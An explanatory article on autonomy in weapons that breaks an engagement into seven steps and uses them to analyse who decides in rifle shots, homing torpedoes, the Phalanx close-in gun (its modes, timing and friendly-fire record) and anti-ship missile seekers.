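# Autonomous weapons and the human in the loop, from Phalanx guns to anti-ship missile seekers

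## The steps of an engagement and who performs them

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human intervention once a person has activated it. Governments have discussed such weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose protocols cover arms such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Most of the public debate concerns drones and artificial intelligence, but navies have for decades used weapons that finish an attack by themselves. The Phalanx, a radar-directed gun on warships, fires at incoming missiles without an order for each shot once its crew has switched it to automatic. Many anti-ship missiles pick out a ship only after launch, using a sensor in the nose. Scharre and Horowitz (2015), in *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, counted at least 30 countries that had or were developing automatic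 defences of the same general type as Phalanx.

Officials often talk as if no such weapons existed. Fox News' *Pentagon moving to ensure human control* quotes Schuyler Moore, chief technology officer of US Central Command, on the Pentagon's belief that the final decision "must and will always" lie with a human in the loop. A human in the loop is a person who approves each attack before the weapon carries it out. Australia's foreign minister, Penny Wong, told the UN Security Council that "decisions of life and death must never be delegated to machines". *Red Lines & AI Warfare* (Byrne, 2026) contrasts her statement with her government's resistance to new law on the subject.

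Part of the contradiction comes from loose wording. Moore was speaking about software that sifts shipping data and video for analysts, which is very different from a gun that has seconds to stop a missile. Military Times' *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026) summarises the Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons as requiring that weapons allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, which is a weaker demand than human approval of every shot. British statements show a similar gap. According to UA.News' *UK backs UN work on autonomous weapons document*, the defence minister Luke Pollard told Parliament that there must be human involvement in the use of weapons that detect, select and engage targets. Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) reports that British defence officials are considering ending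 the requirement that humans always choose the targets. The two positions are compatible, because a person can be involved in an attack without choosing its target. Saxton, who has worked for years in defence technology, asks in *What does "human in the loop" actually mean?* (2026) which loop the phrase refers to and where in it the human is. Answering him requires a list of the steps in an attack.

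### Seven steps, from a rifle to a torpedo

An engagement is one complete attack on one target. People or machines have to detect an object, track its movement, identify it, select it as the target, decide to fire, guide the weapon to it and assess the result. These seven steps are enough to compare very different weapons, though other authors divide the sequence differently. Scharre and Horowitz, for example, list ten tasks, with separate entries for cueing (pointing out a possible target to an operator), prioritising and detonation, but they do not include assessing the result.

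One person with a rifle can perform every step of an engagement. A soldier notices movement at the edge of a wood 300 metres away and follows it through the sight. He recognises an enemy uniform and a machine gun, picks the gunner out of a group of three, and presses the trigger. His aim, which allows for wind and distance, is the only guidance the bullet gets, because nothing can correct it during its flight of about half a second. Then he watches for the effect. The US Army's *Rifle and Carbine* (2016) covers much the same sequence, with headings for target acquisition, aim, trigger control, "calling the shot" (judging from the sight picture where the bullet went) and follow-through.

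A naval contact mine is at the opposite extreme. The crew only chooses where and when to lay it. When a hull presses one of the horns on the mine's casing, an electrical circuit closes and the charge explodes. The mine does not distinguish a neutral freighter from an enemy cruiser, because either can close the circuit. Scharre and Horowitz compare a mine with a toaster because both run on a very simple switch with nobody in control after activation, and differ in risk only because of the tasks they perform.

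The homing torpedoes of the Second World War moved one step, guidance, from the crew to the weapon. The German Zaunkönig, or Wren, which entered service in August 1943, ran straight for 400 metres and then switched on two underwater microphones, which picked up the noise of a ship's propeller and steered the torpedo towards it. At its top speed of 24 knots, the straight run took about half a minute, and the torpedo could then listen and steer for roughly seven minutes more. Scharre and Horowitz call it the first guided munition, although German submarines had carried its short-lived predecessor, the Falke, since March of that year. They also stress that submarine crews launched it at a ship they had already found, not into empty sea in the hope of a hit, so the microphones only corrected the aim. This is a convincing account of normal use, but it omits that the torpedo steered towards noise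 and could not tell the intended ship from a louder one. Allied escorts soon exploited this by towing noisemakers. The American counterpart, which the US Navy named the Mark 24 mine to hide what it could do, searched more actively. Aircraft dropped it near a submarine, and it swam in a preset circle for up to ten minutes, listening.

| Step | Rifle shot | Wren torpedo | Contact mine |
|---|---|---|---|
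| Detect | Soldier | Submarine crew | Mine, by touch |
| Track | Soldier | Submarine crew | Nobody |
| Identify | Soldier | Submarine crew | Nobody |
| Select | Soldier | Submarine crew, unless a louder ship draws the torpedo away | Whichever ship touches the mine |
| Decide to fire | Soldier | Submarine crew | Crew that lays the mine, in advance |
| Guide | Soldier, by aiming before the shot | Torpedo, after 400 metres | Nobody |
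| Assess | Soldier | Submarine crew | Nobody, or a later patrol |

In modern combat, machines also do much of the work before the shot. Scharre and Horowitz describe a fighter pilot who attacks an aircraft beyond visual range. A computer identifies the other aircraft, mostly from radar, and the pilot never sees it, even as an image. He considers its altitude, its speed, its reply (if any) to an electronic friend-or-foe signal and the general situation, then decides whether to attack. The missile may then fly to a point in the air, switch on its own sensor and search for a target that matches its parameters. The pilot decides to fire, but he depends on machines to detect, track and identify the aircraft, and on procedure to ensure that only the intended aircraft is in front of the missile when its sensor switches on.

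How much a human decision at one step matters can therefore depend on who performed the others. The Ukrainian researcher Anna Mysyshyn told the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission of the US Congress in September 2026 that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control," Military Times reports. She was concerned about people who formally approve strikes but lack the information or the time to challenge a computer's recommendation. Conversely, a submarine crew in 1943 could not call back a Wren after launch, but it had found and chosen the ship itself.

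### Automatic, automated, autonomous

Many writers use three similar words for increasing levels of complexity. In the usage that Scharre and Horowitz describe, an *automatic* device, such as a tripwire or a mine, gives a simple mechanical response to its surroundings. An *automated* system follows more complex programmed rules, as Phalanx does when it compares the speed and course of a radar contact with set limits. Some people reserve *autonomous* for machines that direct themselves or learn, so that nobody can predict their behaviour directly from the code. Among current weapons, a drone trained on thousands of images to recognise warships comes closest to this.

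There is no agreed point on the scale where an automated weapon becomes autonomous. According to a talk to CCW diplomats published by CNAS (2015), a Washington think tank, people can disagree about how much complexity makes an automated machine autonomous. The political scientist Heather Roff raises the same difficulty in an article by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from technology. Specialists also label the same weapons differently. SIPRI's *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017), from the Stockholm peace research institute, sorts air defences into "automatic" and "semi-automatic", while Scharre and Horowitz call them human-supervised autonomous systems.

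Complexity still matters to engineers because it affects how they test a machine and how the machine fails. Joseph Chapa, a former officer and scholar of military ethics, told the same congressional commission that systems built on statistical inference can produce very different outputs after small changes in their inputs, and that investigators may struggle to reconstruct how a system reached a recommendation. A gun with fixed speed limits can also fire at the wrong object, but an engineer can look up the limit that allowed the object to qualify as a target.

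Diplomats trying to write rules at the CCW talks need to establish whether a person decided on a given attack, so they define autonomous weapons by function. As the Turkish broadcaster Anews explains, a lethal autonomous weapon system selects and engages targets without human intervention in those functions. It may or may not contain artificial intelligence, and its operator may not know exactly what it will strike, or when and where. A weapon with a crude trigger and one with a trained neural network both meet this definition if they attack without waiting for a person.

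States also have an interest in how autonomous weapons are defined, since a broad definition could bring weapons they already have under new rules. Scharre and Horowitz argue that autonomous weapons, whatever they turn out to be, generally do not exist yet, so a definition that covers large numbers of existing weapons is almost certainly wrong. Their premise fairly describes what campaigners feared in 2015, but it does not show that older weapons cannot select their own targets, and their paper lists a few that do. American policy has not kept the terms distinct either. The Pentagon directive, which CNAS (2023) published with comments, applies to autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons "including guided munitions that are capable of automated target selection". Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* concluded in July 2026 that the term "autonomous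 weapons" still has no settled meaning.

An older engineering scheme shows how much the two approaches can differ. The National Research Council's *Autonomous Vehicles in Support of Naval Operations* (2005), a study of uncrewed craft for the US Navy and Marine Corps, divided autonomous systems into scripted, supervised and intelligent ones. A scripted system carries out a preplanned sequence using built-in physical models, and no human interacts with it after release. The council's examples are smart bombs and guided weapons. A supervised system automates some or all of its planning, sensing and monitoring, while people make decisions and interpret the sensor data over a radio link. In an intelligent system, software also does those mental tasks, choosing among planned options, interpreting sensor data, diagnosing faults and coordinating with other machines. An engineer would consider the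 guided weapon the simplest of these, but a diplomat who asks when a person last had a say would worry about it more than about the supervised drone, which has far more elaborate electronics but also an operator on the radio link.

The council also doubted that a single scale could capture all this. It compared a four-level scale from an uncrewed combat aircraft programme with a ten-level Army scale and found that the middle levels of such scales often did not correspond. It proposed plotting the complexity of the mission against the share of the required work that the system does without human help. On this plot, a thermostat is 100 per cent autonomous at a trivial task, while a crewed fighter performs a very complex mission with little autonomy beyond its autopilot. The council then multiplied the two quantities into a single "mission autonomy" score from 1 to 10. This loses much of the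 benefit of separating them, because a simple device that needs nobody and a complex one that needs a pilot can get the same score. For weapons, it is more useful to consider each step separately and identify who performs it.

### A ship that steers itself and a gun that fires itself

Asking who performs each task also helps separate the autonomy of a platform (the ship, aircraft or vehicle) from the autonomy of the weapon it carries. At the lowest level of the four-level scale just mentioned, "manual operation", a human directs every mission function, but "the vehicle still flies autonomously", according to the National Research Council. An uncrewed patrol boat may likewise hold its course and avoid collisions on its own, but fire its gun only after an operator ashore has looked at a target and given the order. A frigate with 200 people aboard has the more autonomous weapon if it carries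 a Phalanx in automatic mode, even though the boat looks more like a robot.

Unarmed craft can also perform the *detecting* and *identifying* steps. In April 2003 the US Navy demonstrated an uncrewed underwater vehicle that found surface threats using video and intercepted radio signals. Its job was to report their type, location and bearing to a controlling submarine, and people remained responsible for every later step. For this reason, *So Just What Is a Killer Robot?* (2020), an article in the US military journal *Wild Blue Yonder*, asks negotiators to define autonomy by function and to stop treating uncrewed platforms and autonomous weapons as one subject.

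The separation is less clear in practice. Scharre and Horowitz count the munition, the launching platform, the sensors and the communications links as parts of the "weapon system", because an attack needs them all. If the patrol boat's computer both steers towards a contact and passes it to the gun as a target, someone who examines only the gun will miss the step in which the computer chose the target.

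### Three rules for whoever decides

International humanitarian law (IHL), which governs conduct in armed conflict, applies to autonomous weapons as it does to any others. Three of its rules concern the steps of an engagement.

*Distinction* requires attackers to target only combatants and military objectives. A missile crew may fire at an enemy frigate but not at the ferry passing behind it. *Proportionality* forbids an attack when the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete military advantage. A commander may not sink a small patrol boat tied up beside a crowded passenger ship if hundreds of passengers would probably die for so little gain. *Precautions in attack* require commanders to do what is feasible to verify the target and spare civilians. Before launching at a radar contact, a crew that has time checks it against its identification signals and a second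 sensor, and calls off the attack if the contact proves to be a merchant ship.

The rules apply to different steps. Distinction depends mainly on identification and selection. A machine can do some of that work by comparing what it senses with a target profile, the stored description of speed, radar echo, heat or shape that an object must match before the weapon attacks it. Proportionality applies to the decision to fire, which requires judging who else is nearby and what the attack is worth at that moment. A target profile that describes a ship's hull contains neither piece of information. Precautions apply throughout the engagement, until nobody can stop the weapon any more.

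Judging a target is harder when the weapon takes longer to reach it. A soldier with a rifle judges what he can see half a second before the bullet arrives. A cruise missile can fly for several hours, and Scharre and Horowitz note that its users then base their decision on the nature of the target and a general estimate of the danger to civilians at its location, without a current view of either. If the target is a building, that estimate may hold for the whole flight. But ships move, as do the ferries and fishing boats around them, so a crew firing at a distant ship has to predict which vessels will be there when the missile's seeker starts searching.

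## How Phalanx works and what its crew decides

Phalanx is a warship's last defence after its longer-range missiles and decoys have failed to stop an attack. The US Navy has had it in service since 1980. The gun reaches only a few kilometres and an engagement lasts seconds, so the crew is short of time but does not have to predict where other ships will be in several hours. *Close-in Weapons Systems* (Kunstmann, 2025), an article from the Navy centre that tests the gun, describes it as created for "automated responses that exceed human reaction times".

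Phalanx combines a six-barrelled 20 mm Gatling gun, two radar antennas under a white dome, and the computer that connects them on a single mount. It needs little from the ship apart from electricity and cooling water, so it can keep working after damage elsewhere on board. According to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), it engages missiles and low-flying aircraft without assistance from the ship's other systems. But when it operates alone, it has only the information its own sensors collect.

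### One engagement in order

The search antenna sweeps the area around the ship and measures the bearing, range, speed, heading and altitude of each contact. The computer forms a rough track and compares it with the gun's target profile, which describes how a target moves. It discards contacts that are moving away. If a contact is coming closer but not heading straight for the ship, the computer uses its course and speed to work out whether it could still turn and hit the ship. It also checks that the contact's speed lies between a minimum and a maximum, both of which the operator can adjust within the system's limits.

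A cruise missile flying at the ship at 300 metres per second passes all these tests, while a departing helicopter fails the first. An allied jet returning to its carrier might pass them all, because none of them establishes identity and the basic gun does not check friend-or-foe signals.

Once a contact has passed, the mount swings towards it and the second antenna takes over tracking at about 8 km. This antenna covers a much smaller area far more precisely. The computer holds fire until the probability of a hit is highest, usually at around 2 km, and then the gun fires 50 or 75 rounds a second, depending on the version.

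Unlike older anti-aircraft guns, Phalanx corrects its own aim as it fires. An ordinary fire-control computer aims where it predicts the target will be, and an error in the prediction persists until somebody notices it. Phalanx's radar tracks both the missile and the outgoing bullets, and its computer shifts the barrels to close the gap between their paths. The National Research Council's *Naval Forces' Capability for Theater Missile Defense* (2001) calls this "closed-loop tracking of targets and bullets". It also lists a deliberate scatter of the bullets, which makes up for small errors of aim. The gun fires 75 rounds a second at a muzzle velocity of 1,100 metres per second, so the bullets leave it about 15 metres apart, and several can pass close to the missile without hitting it.

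The gun also stops firing by itself. GulfLINK's *Phalanx Close-In Weapons System*, a fact sheet on a Pentagon website about the Gulf War, lists kill assessment and cease fire among the automatic functions. The computer uses the radar track to assess whether the target is still a threat, and then the system resumes its search. In automatic mode, the machine performs all seven steps of an engagement. Its identification is crude because it can determine that an object is moving like a missile that could hit the ship, but cannot determine whose it is.

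### Automatic, manual and standby

The crew controls the gun from a local panel or a remote one in the combat information centre, the room where officers direct the ship's weapons and sensors. *Close-In Weapon System Radar*, a US Navy training text, describes two main modes. In automatic mode, the computer determines which contact is a threat, attacks it and assesses the result. In manual mode, the gun searches and tests for threats in the same way, but then displays "recommend fire", and the operator has to fire it.

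The two modes differ only in who decides to fire. In manual mode, the computer still finds the target and picks it out from other contacts, but the operator can refuse its recommendation to fire. He may have good reason to refuse if he knows something the gun's radar cannot detect, such as that a friendly aircraft is due from that direction. If he knows only what the display shows, his approval adds very little.

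Block 1B, a version of Phalanx developed in the late 1990s, added an infrared camera for use against small boats, helicopters and other targets that the original gun handled poorly. The operator can identify the target by eye, and the National Research Council marks the camera as "man-in-the-loop". Having a person identify boats is sensible. A fishing boat and an attack boat may approach at the same speed, so movement alone would be a poor guide, and the crew has far more time to look at a boat than at a missile.

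The crew's advance choices matter more against missiles. The crew sets the mode, the speed limits and the ship's heading. The heading affects what the gun can cover because the mount turns no more than 150 degrees to either side of its centreline. Crews must also keep the gun from firing at the ship's own masts or at friendly vessels nearby, but little is public about how navies block off sectors or when they order a gun to hold fire. It is also unclear who may order the automatic mode. The training text describes the panels but doesn't name a responsible officer, and the rule may well vary between navies and with the level of threat.

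During an engagement, the operator can manually override the gun to make it break off from a target. American policy classes such weapons as operator-supervised. The override is useful only if somebody notices an error before the burst ends.

The crew's choice of mode can also keep the gun from firing when it should. On 17 May 1987 an Iraqi fighter fired two Exocet missiles at USS Stark, an American frigate in the Persian Gulf, and killed 37 of its crew. The ship's Phalanx never fired. According to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Stark Report*, the crew placed it in "standby mode" at about 21:08, a minute before the first missile hit, and the second followed 20 to 30 seconds later. The Los Angeles Times' *Stark's Missile System May Have Been Malfunctioning* quotes an unnamed source who believed the gun would have worked "if they had flipped the switch to automatic" but did not claim it was fully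 functional in all modes. In manual mode the radar should at least have tracked the missiles and sounded an alarm, but the captain said he received no such warning. The choice of mode is enough to explain why the gun did not fire, but it may not explain the missing alarm.

### The time budget

The National Research Council gives the gun a range of 5 km down to 300 metres, with low effectiveness beyond a few kilometres and inside 500 metres. At short range, breaking the missile's wings or engine no longer protects the ship, because the wreck has enough momentum to reach it. Only detonating the warhead still helps. The useful range is therefore about 1,500 to 300 metres. The table gives the time a missile takes to cover these distances at 300 metres per second, slightly below the speed of sound, and at 900 metres per second, well over twice the speed of sound.

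| | Missile at 300 m/s | Missile at 900 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| From 5 km to the ship | 17 seconds | 5.6 seconds |
| From 5 km to 1,500 m | 12 seconds | 3.9 seconds |
| From 1,500 m to 300 m | 4 seconds | 1.3 seconds |
| Rounds fired over the last stretch, at 75 a second | 300 | 100 |

The bullets' flight time also limits the gun's ability to correct its aim. Ignoring air resistance, a bullet that leaves the barrel when the slower missile is 1,500 metres away meets it 1.1 seconds later, at about 1,180 metres. The radar can't measure how far the bullet missed until then. The corrected bullets meet the missile at about 930 metres, and the next correction takes effect at about 730 metres. Even with an instantaneous computer, the gun gets about six cycles before the slower missile is within 300 metres, and two against the faster one. In practice the gun corrects continuously rather than in separate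 cycles, but the delay is the same.

The operator has to decide within the same seconds. Suppose he needs two seconds to read the "recommend fire" display and press the button. If the recommendation appears when the slower missile is 1,500 metres away, the delay takes up half the useful firing time, in which the gun could have fired 150 of the 300 rounds. The faster missile would hit the ship before he pressed the button.

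If the recommendation comes earlier, at 5 km, the operator has nearly 12 seconds before the slower missile enters the useful stretch, which is enough time to approve the shot. Manual mode can therefore work against a single subsonic missile if the radar detects it early and the operator is already watching. He could perhaps ask a colleague one question before pressing the button, but he would hardly have time to investigate a doubtful contact. Against the faster missile he has under four seconds, and even less if a second missile follows close behind.

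The ship's other defences add little time. In the training text, less than a minute passes between first detecting an anti-ship missile and engaging it. The crew can make meaningful decisions only beforehand, when they judge whether an attack is likely enough, and the surroundings clear enough, to switch the gun to automatic.

Ammunition also limits how long Phalanx can fire. Defense Industry Daily's *Phalanx CIWS* (close-in weapon system) lists the magazine at 1,550 rounds, or 21 seconds of firing at the full rate. That is enough for about five four-second bursts before the gun needs reloading.

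### Goalkeeper, land bases and Aegis

Other navies arrived at a similar solution. Goalkeeper, a Dutch gun from the same period, fires heavier 30 mm shells at 70 a second. Once active, it carries out the whole process by itself, including choosing the next target by priority. *Phalanx Close-In Weapon System (CIWS)* (2024), a brochure from General Dynamics Ordnance and Tactical Systems, which makes the Phalanx gun, claims that Phalanx is the "only deployed CIWS capable of completely autonomous" search, engagement and kill assessment. This is hard to accept if Goalkeeper works as described.

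Goalkeeper also has a friend-or-foe check, which the basic Phalanx lacks. It reportedly takes 5.5 seconds from detection to destroy a sea-skimming missile flying at twice the speed of sound, opening fire at 1,500 metres and destroying the missile at 300. The missile covers those 1,200 metres in less than two seconds, which leaves the system a little under four seconds between detection and the first shot.

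In 2005 the US Army began to use a Phalanx on a trailer to protect bases in Iraq from rockets, artillery shells and mortar bombs. This land version, known as Centurion, takes data from radars other than its own. Software predicts the path of the incoming round, ranks the targets, sounds alarms for soldiers in the open and passes the data to the gun. Defense Industry Daily describes the Phalanx gun as able to fire "either autonomously or under manual command", but gives little detail on what the operator of the land version does. Unlike the naval ammunition, Centurion's explosive rounds destroy themselves if they do not hit anything, because they could otherwise come down on soldiers or in a nearby town. Naval rounds that miss usually fall into the sea.

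On some ships, the Navy has connected Phalanx to Aegis, the radar and command system of American cruisers and destroyers, and on others to the Ship Self-Defense System. That system combines contacts from several radars with friend-or-foe signals and detections of a missile's own radar emissions. According to the training text, the crew can have it only display "recommend engage" or put it in automatic mode, in which it fires guns and missiles, jams the attacker's radar and launches decoys. Aegis offers a similar choice. Its computers control the weapons automatically "if desired", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Shielding U.S. Warships*.

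Such a network can prevent some of the errors a gun would make alone, because it has data on which contacts have answered a friend-or-foe signal and where the ship's own decoys are. But one switch now activates several weapons, including missiles that reach much farther than a gun, so a mistaken identification can kill somebody much farther from the ship.

### The record

Phalanx has killed at least two people on its own side, both in exercises with target drones off the American East Coast. In February 1983 the gun on the frigate USS Antrim hit its target drone at close range. Debris bounced off the sea into the ship and started a fire, and a civilian instructor died. The gun had worked as intended, and the accident resulted from its short range.

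The second death, which is harder to explain, occurred on 11 October 1989, when the cargo ship USS El Paso fired at a drone about 80 miles southeast of Norfolk, Virginia. The gun hit the drone, then fired at it again as it fell towards the sea. Rounds struck the bridge of the amphibious assault ship USS Iwo Jima, killing the navigator and injuring another sailor. The Navy initially left open whether bullets or fragments had hit the two men.

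The gun engaged the same drone twice, which suggests it was in automatic mode, but neither the mode nor the official division of blame is confirmed. If the gun fired again by itself, it probably followed its criteria for engaging a target, since a falling drone can still be approaching the ship at speed. The weak point would then be the kill assessment, which failed to distinguish wreckage from a working missile. Human planners had also designed an exercise in which a crewed ship could end up in the line of fire.

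On 25 February 1991, the frigate USS Jarrett was two to three miles from the battleship USS Missouri off Kuwait when Missouri launched chaff, bundles of radar-reflecting material that decoy missiles. Jarrett's Phalanx fired a quick burst at the chaff. An official account, GulfLINK's *TAB H -- Friendly-fire Incidents*, states that the gun was in automatic engagement mode and attributes the burst to a malfunction, but gives no technical explanation. Missouri's former executive officer estimated that four rounds hit the battleship. One penetrated thin metal and passed through a guest cabin. There were no casualties.

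Sources disagree about when the burst happened. GulfLINK places it in the engagement in which the British destroyer HMS Gloucester shot down an Iraqi Silkworm missile. Parken (2023), in *Battleship Missouri’s Sailors Brace For Incoming Missiles In Intense Desert Storm Video*, dates that attack to before dawn and the burst to a false alarm in the afternoon. In this account, Gloucester had left by then, and another destroyer, HMS Exeter, had mistaken smoke from a burning oil well for a sign of a missile launch. Jarrett's crew had already set its gun to engage automatically, and the gun locked on to chaff that had fallen between the two ships.

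It is also uncertain whether the gun malfunctioned. Chaff drifting with the wind should be too slow to pass a minimum-speed test, which supports the Pentagon's explanation that it did. But chaff moves fast just after launch, and some of Missouri's was travelling towards Jarrett, so it may briefly have met the gun's criteria. If so, the gun worked as designed and the fault lay in its settings, which allowed automatic fire towards a friendly battleship. In either case, no blocked sector stopped the burst.

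A Japanese inquiry blamed the crew for the next accident. On 4 June 1996, during an exercise west of Hawaii, the Phalanx on the Japanese destroyer Yugiri shot down an American A-6 Intruder that was towing a target past the ship at 340 knots, or about 175 metres per second. Both airmen ejected, and a boat from the destroyer rescued them. A Japanese navy official first suspected a mechanical problem, according to The Virginian-Pilot's *Japan Accidentally Downs U.S. Fighter* (1996). The Virginian-Pilot's *Human Error Cited in Downing of Navy Plane by Japanese* (1996) reported that by October the inquiry had found errors by the gunnery officer and the captain. The gunnery officer had given the order to fire before the aircraft had left the area the gun could engage.

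The firing mode is unknown. An order to fire may suggest manual mode, but it could equally have been an order to switch the gun to automatic. The gun locked on to the wrong object. Its movement tests could not have prevented this, because an aircraft and the target it tows fly on the same course at the same speed, but the crew knew that an American aircraft was towing the target.

How much time they had to use this knowledge depends on the length of the cable, which the two governments disagreed about. *The Last Time A Japanese Warship Shot Down A U.S. Navy Plane* (Newdick, 2021) reports that American officials put the target 2.5 miles behind the aircraft, while a Japanese defence official said the cable was 100 metres long. The longer cable would have put the target 23 seconds behind the aircraft, giving a careful officer time to let the aircraft pass before firing. If the gap was only about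 half a second, as the shorter cable implies, the people who planned the exercise would deserve more of the blame than the gunnery officer. Newdick notes that newer versions of Phalanx have since added a camera that lets crews check by eye what the gun is tracking.

The interception by USS Gravely is the one clear success among these cases. On 30 January 2024 the Houthis, the armed movement that controls much of Yemen, fired an anti-ship cruise missile that came within a mile of the American destroyer in the Red Sea before the ship's Phalanx shot it down. Nobody was hurt. A missile flying at 300 metres per second covers a mile in a little over five seconds, so it is plausible that the gun was in automatic mode, but the mode is not public. Much of the other evidence that Phalanx can stop missiles comes from exercises. The National Research Council records successes in them against Exocets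 and Harpoons, but also a limited capability against manoeuvring targets.

### What keeps the gun within bounds

Phalanx has had few accidents for a weapon that more than 20 navies have used, largely because of what it shoots at. Hardly anything except a weapon flies towards a warship at several hundred metres per second, so in a battle at sea even crude criteria based on movement are usually enough to identify a threat. The known errors involved objects that moved this way or may have done so briefly: a falling drone, a friendly jet, and possibly a bundle of chaff. Such objects are more common in exercises and crowded formations than in an empty ocean.

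Phalanx's short range also limits the damage it can do. Its bullets travel about 5.5 km at most, and those that struck Missouri had lost so much energy that all but one bounced off. Anyone a Phalanx can endanger is close enough for its crew to know about them, while people endangered by a missile that finds its target beyond the horizon rarely are.

The gun stays on a ship with a crew who know which friendly aircraft are in the air and what the day's exercise involves. They share the danger if the gun fails or debris hits the ship, as it did on USS Antrim. They can also turn the gun off, but if an operator recognises a mistake two seconds into a burst, the gun has already fired up to 150 rounds. The off switch is most useful in the hours before an attack, when the crew can still weigh the chance of an incoming missile against the risk to everyone else within range.

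## How anti-ship missiles find their targets

An anti-ship missile often attacks a ship that the people who fired it cannot see. A radar antenna 25 metres above the water can detect the upper parts of another ship out to about 40 km, beyond which the curve of the Earth hides them, but many anti-ship missiles fly 100 km or more. The crew therefore fires at a position that an aircraft or another ship has reported, and the missile must use its seeker, the sensor and processor in its nose, to find the ship at the end of its flight.

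Engineers call these missiles fire-and-forget weapons because they need no guidance from the launcher after release. A crew firing over the horizon can aim only at an area of sea. The seeker finds a ship there minutes later, a method called lock-on after launch, and that ship may not be the one the crew chose.

### From launch to impact

The American Harpoon, a typical anti-ship missile, flies just above the waves and finds its target by radar, like the French Exocet. According to The National Interest's *Warships Destroyed*, McDonnell Douglas developed the Harpoon in response to the sinking of the Israeli destroyer Eilat in 1967, and more than thirty nations have used it.

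Suppose a frigate's helicopter reports an enemy destroyer 100 km to the north, heading east at 20 knots. The captain decides to attack, and the crew enters the destroyer's position, course and speed. The launch computer uses these to predict where the destroyer will be when the missile arrives. The crew can also plan a route with turns, for instance to go around an island. People make all the choices at this stage, though the helicopter crew may have misidentified the ship.

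After launch, the missile steers by instruments that measure its own turns and changes of speed, while an altimeter keeps it at the right height. Its seeker is off for most of the flight, so it has no information about any ship. If the destroyer turns back to the west, the missile still flies to the originally predicted position.

The seeker switches on at a point fixed before launch, and the area it can search from there is called the acquisition basket. A small basket around the target's predicted position contains few other ships, but the target may have left it by the time the seeker switches on. A larger basket will probably still contain the target, though it may also include civilian ships such as tankers and trawlers. If a crew knows the target's direction but not its distance, it can set a Harpoon to switch on its radar early and search along the whole line, where any ship could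 then become the target.

The seeker's radar sweeps from side to side, sends out pulses and measures the direction, distance and strength of the echoes. Waves reflect radar too, so the processor discards weak echoes. This removes most echoes from the sea and perhaps those from a small wooden boat, but a ferry's echo is far too strong to be discarded.

If one echo remains, the missile attacks it. If several remain, it picks one by a simple rule, which may be to take the first acceptable echo, the strongest, or the one nearest to the expected position, depending on the design. If the destroyer is exactly where the crew predicted and a large container ship is 5 km closer to the missile, a seeker that takes the first echo attacks the container ship, and one that takes the strongest very probably does too. A seeker that takes the echo nearest to the expected position finds the destroyer, but this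 rule also fails if the destroyer has turned away and the container ship has moved into its place.

In the last seconds, the missile steers towards the echo it has picked, and a fuse sets off the warhead. Nobody on the frigate sees any of this, so the captain has to send the helicopter back to learn the result.

| Step | What the crew chose | What the missile chose |
|---|---|---|
| Target position entered | The ship, its reported position and the route | Nothing |
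| Flight to the area | Nothing more, unless there is a radio link | Nothing; it follows the route |
| Seeker switched on | The point, in advance | Nothing |
| Search | The area, in advance | Which echoes are strong enough to count |
| Choice among echoes | Nothing, except by firing when few other ships are near | The echo to attack |
| Attack | Nothing | The final path to the ship |

The target profile of such a seeker is little more than a large metal object at sea. Crews protect other ships mainly by firing only when they have good reason to think the intended ship is the only suitable target in the area the seeker will search. American policy classes homing missiles as "semi-autonomous" only if their use relies on procedures of this kind.

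### How far a ship can move

The area a missile must search depends on how far the target can move during the missile's flight. StrategyPage's *Chinese Anti-Ship Missiles in Lebanon* (2006) gives the speed of the C-802, a Chinese missile, as about 250 metres per second. At that speed, a missile takes 400 seconds to fly 100 km, while a warship doing 30 knots (15.4 metres per second) covers about 6 km. If the launch crew does not know the warship's course, the ship could be anywhere in a circle with that radius, an area of about 120 square km.

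At a range of 400 km, the flight lasts 1,600 seconds, or nearly 27 minutes. The ship can move almost 25 km, and the circle covers about 1,900 square km. The range is four times as long but the area is sixteen times as large, because the radius grows in proportion to the flight time and the area grows with the square of the radius:

area = π × (range × ship's speed ÷ missile's speed)²

A missile twice as fast would reduce the area where the target could be to a quarter. Delay before launch enlarges that area. If the position report is ten minutes old when the missile leaves the ship, the target has had an extra ten minutes to move.

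| Range | Area with a fresh report | Area with a report ten minutes old |
|---|---|---|
| 100 km | 120 sq km | 750 sq km |
| 400 km | 1,900 sq km | 3,600 sq km |

These figures are worst cases, because warships rarely sail at 30 knots for long and a ship that holds a steady course will be close to its predicted position. But the crew cannot count on a steady course once the target has noticed the attack or reached the end of a patrol line.

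Other ships also move into and out of the circle. If there is on average one other vessel per 200 square km of sea, the smaller circle contains an average of 0.6 other vessels and the larger one almost ten. If they are scattered at random, the chance that the target is alone falls from about 55 per cent in the smaller circle to less than one in ten thousand in the larger. Real traffic bunches in shipping lanes, so the target is more likely to be alone than these figures suggest in the open ocean, and less likely near a port.

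At 100 km, a crew can therefore often meaningfully choose the ship by checking that nothing else is near it. At 400 km, the same crew would have to account for about ten other vessels and predict their movements for almost half an hour. Sending the missile a fresh position halfway through the flight would leave the target only 800 seconds to move and shrink the area to about 480 square km. But somebody has to watch the enemy ship to get that position, and a radio link has to carry it. If the enemy has shot down the aircraft watching the ship or jammed the link, only the seeker can distinguish between the ships in the area.

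The anti-ship Tomahawk was among the first Tomahawk versions, which the US Navy declared ready for service in March 1983, according to *Raytheon (General Dynamics) AGM/BGM/RGM/UGM-109 Tomahawk*. It could fly more than 400 km and, if it did not find its target where expected, search for it in a set pattern. Seaforces Online's *rgm-109 tomahawk ugm tlam* records that it homed by radar and that the Navy withdrew it in 1994 and converted it to attack targets on land.

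The usual explanation for the withdrawal is that commanders seldom had a position recent enough to be confident the missile would hit the intended ship rather than a neutral one. The calculation above makes this plausible. But the Soviet Union had also collapsed, leaving far fewer hostile warships to attack in the open ocean, and the Gulf War of 1991 had created a demand for missiles that could hit buildings. How much each reason counted is uncertain. The conversion fits both explanations, since a building does not move during a 27-minute flight.

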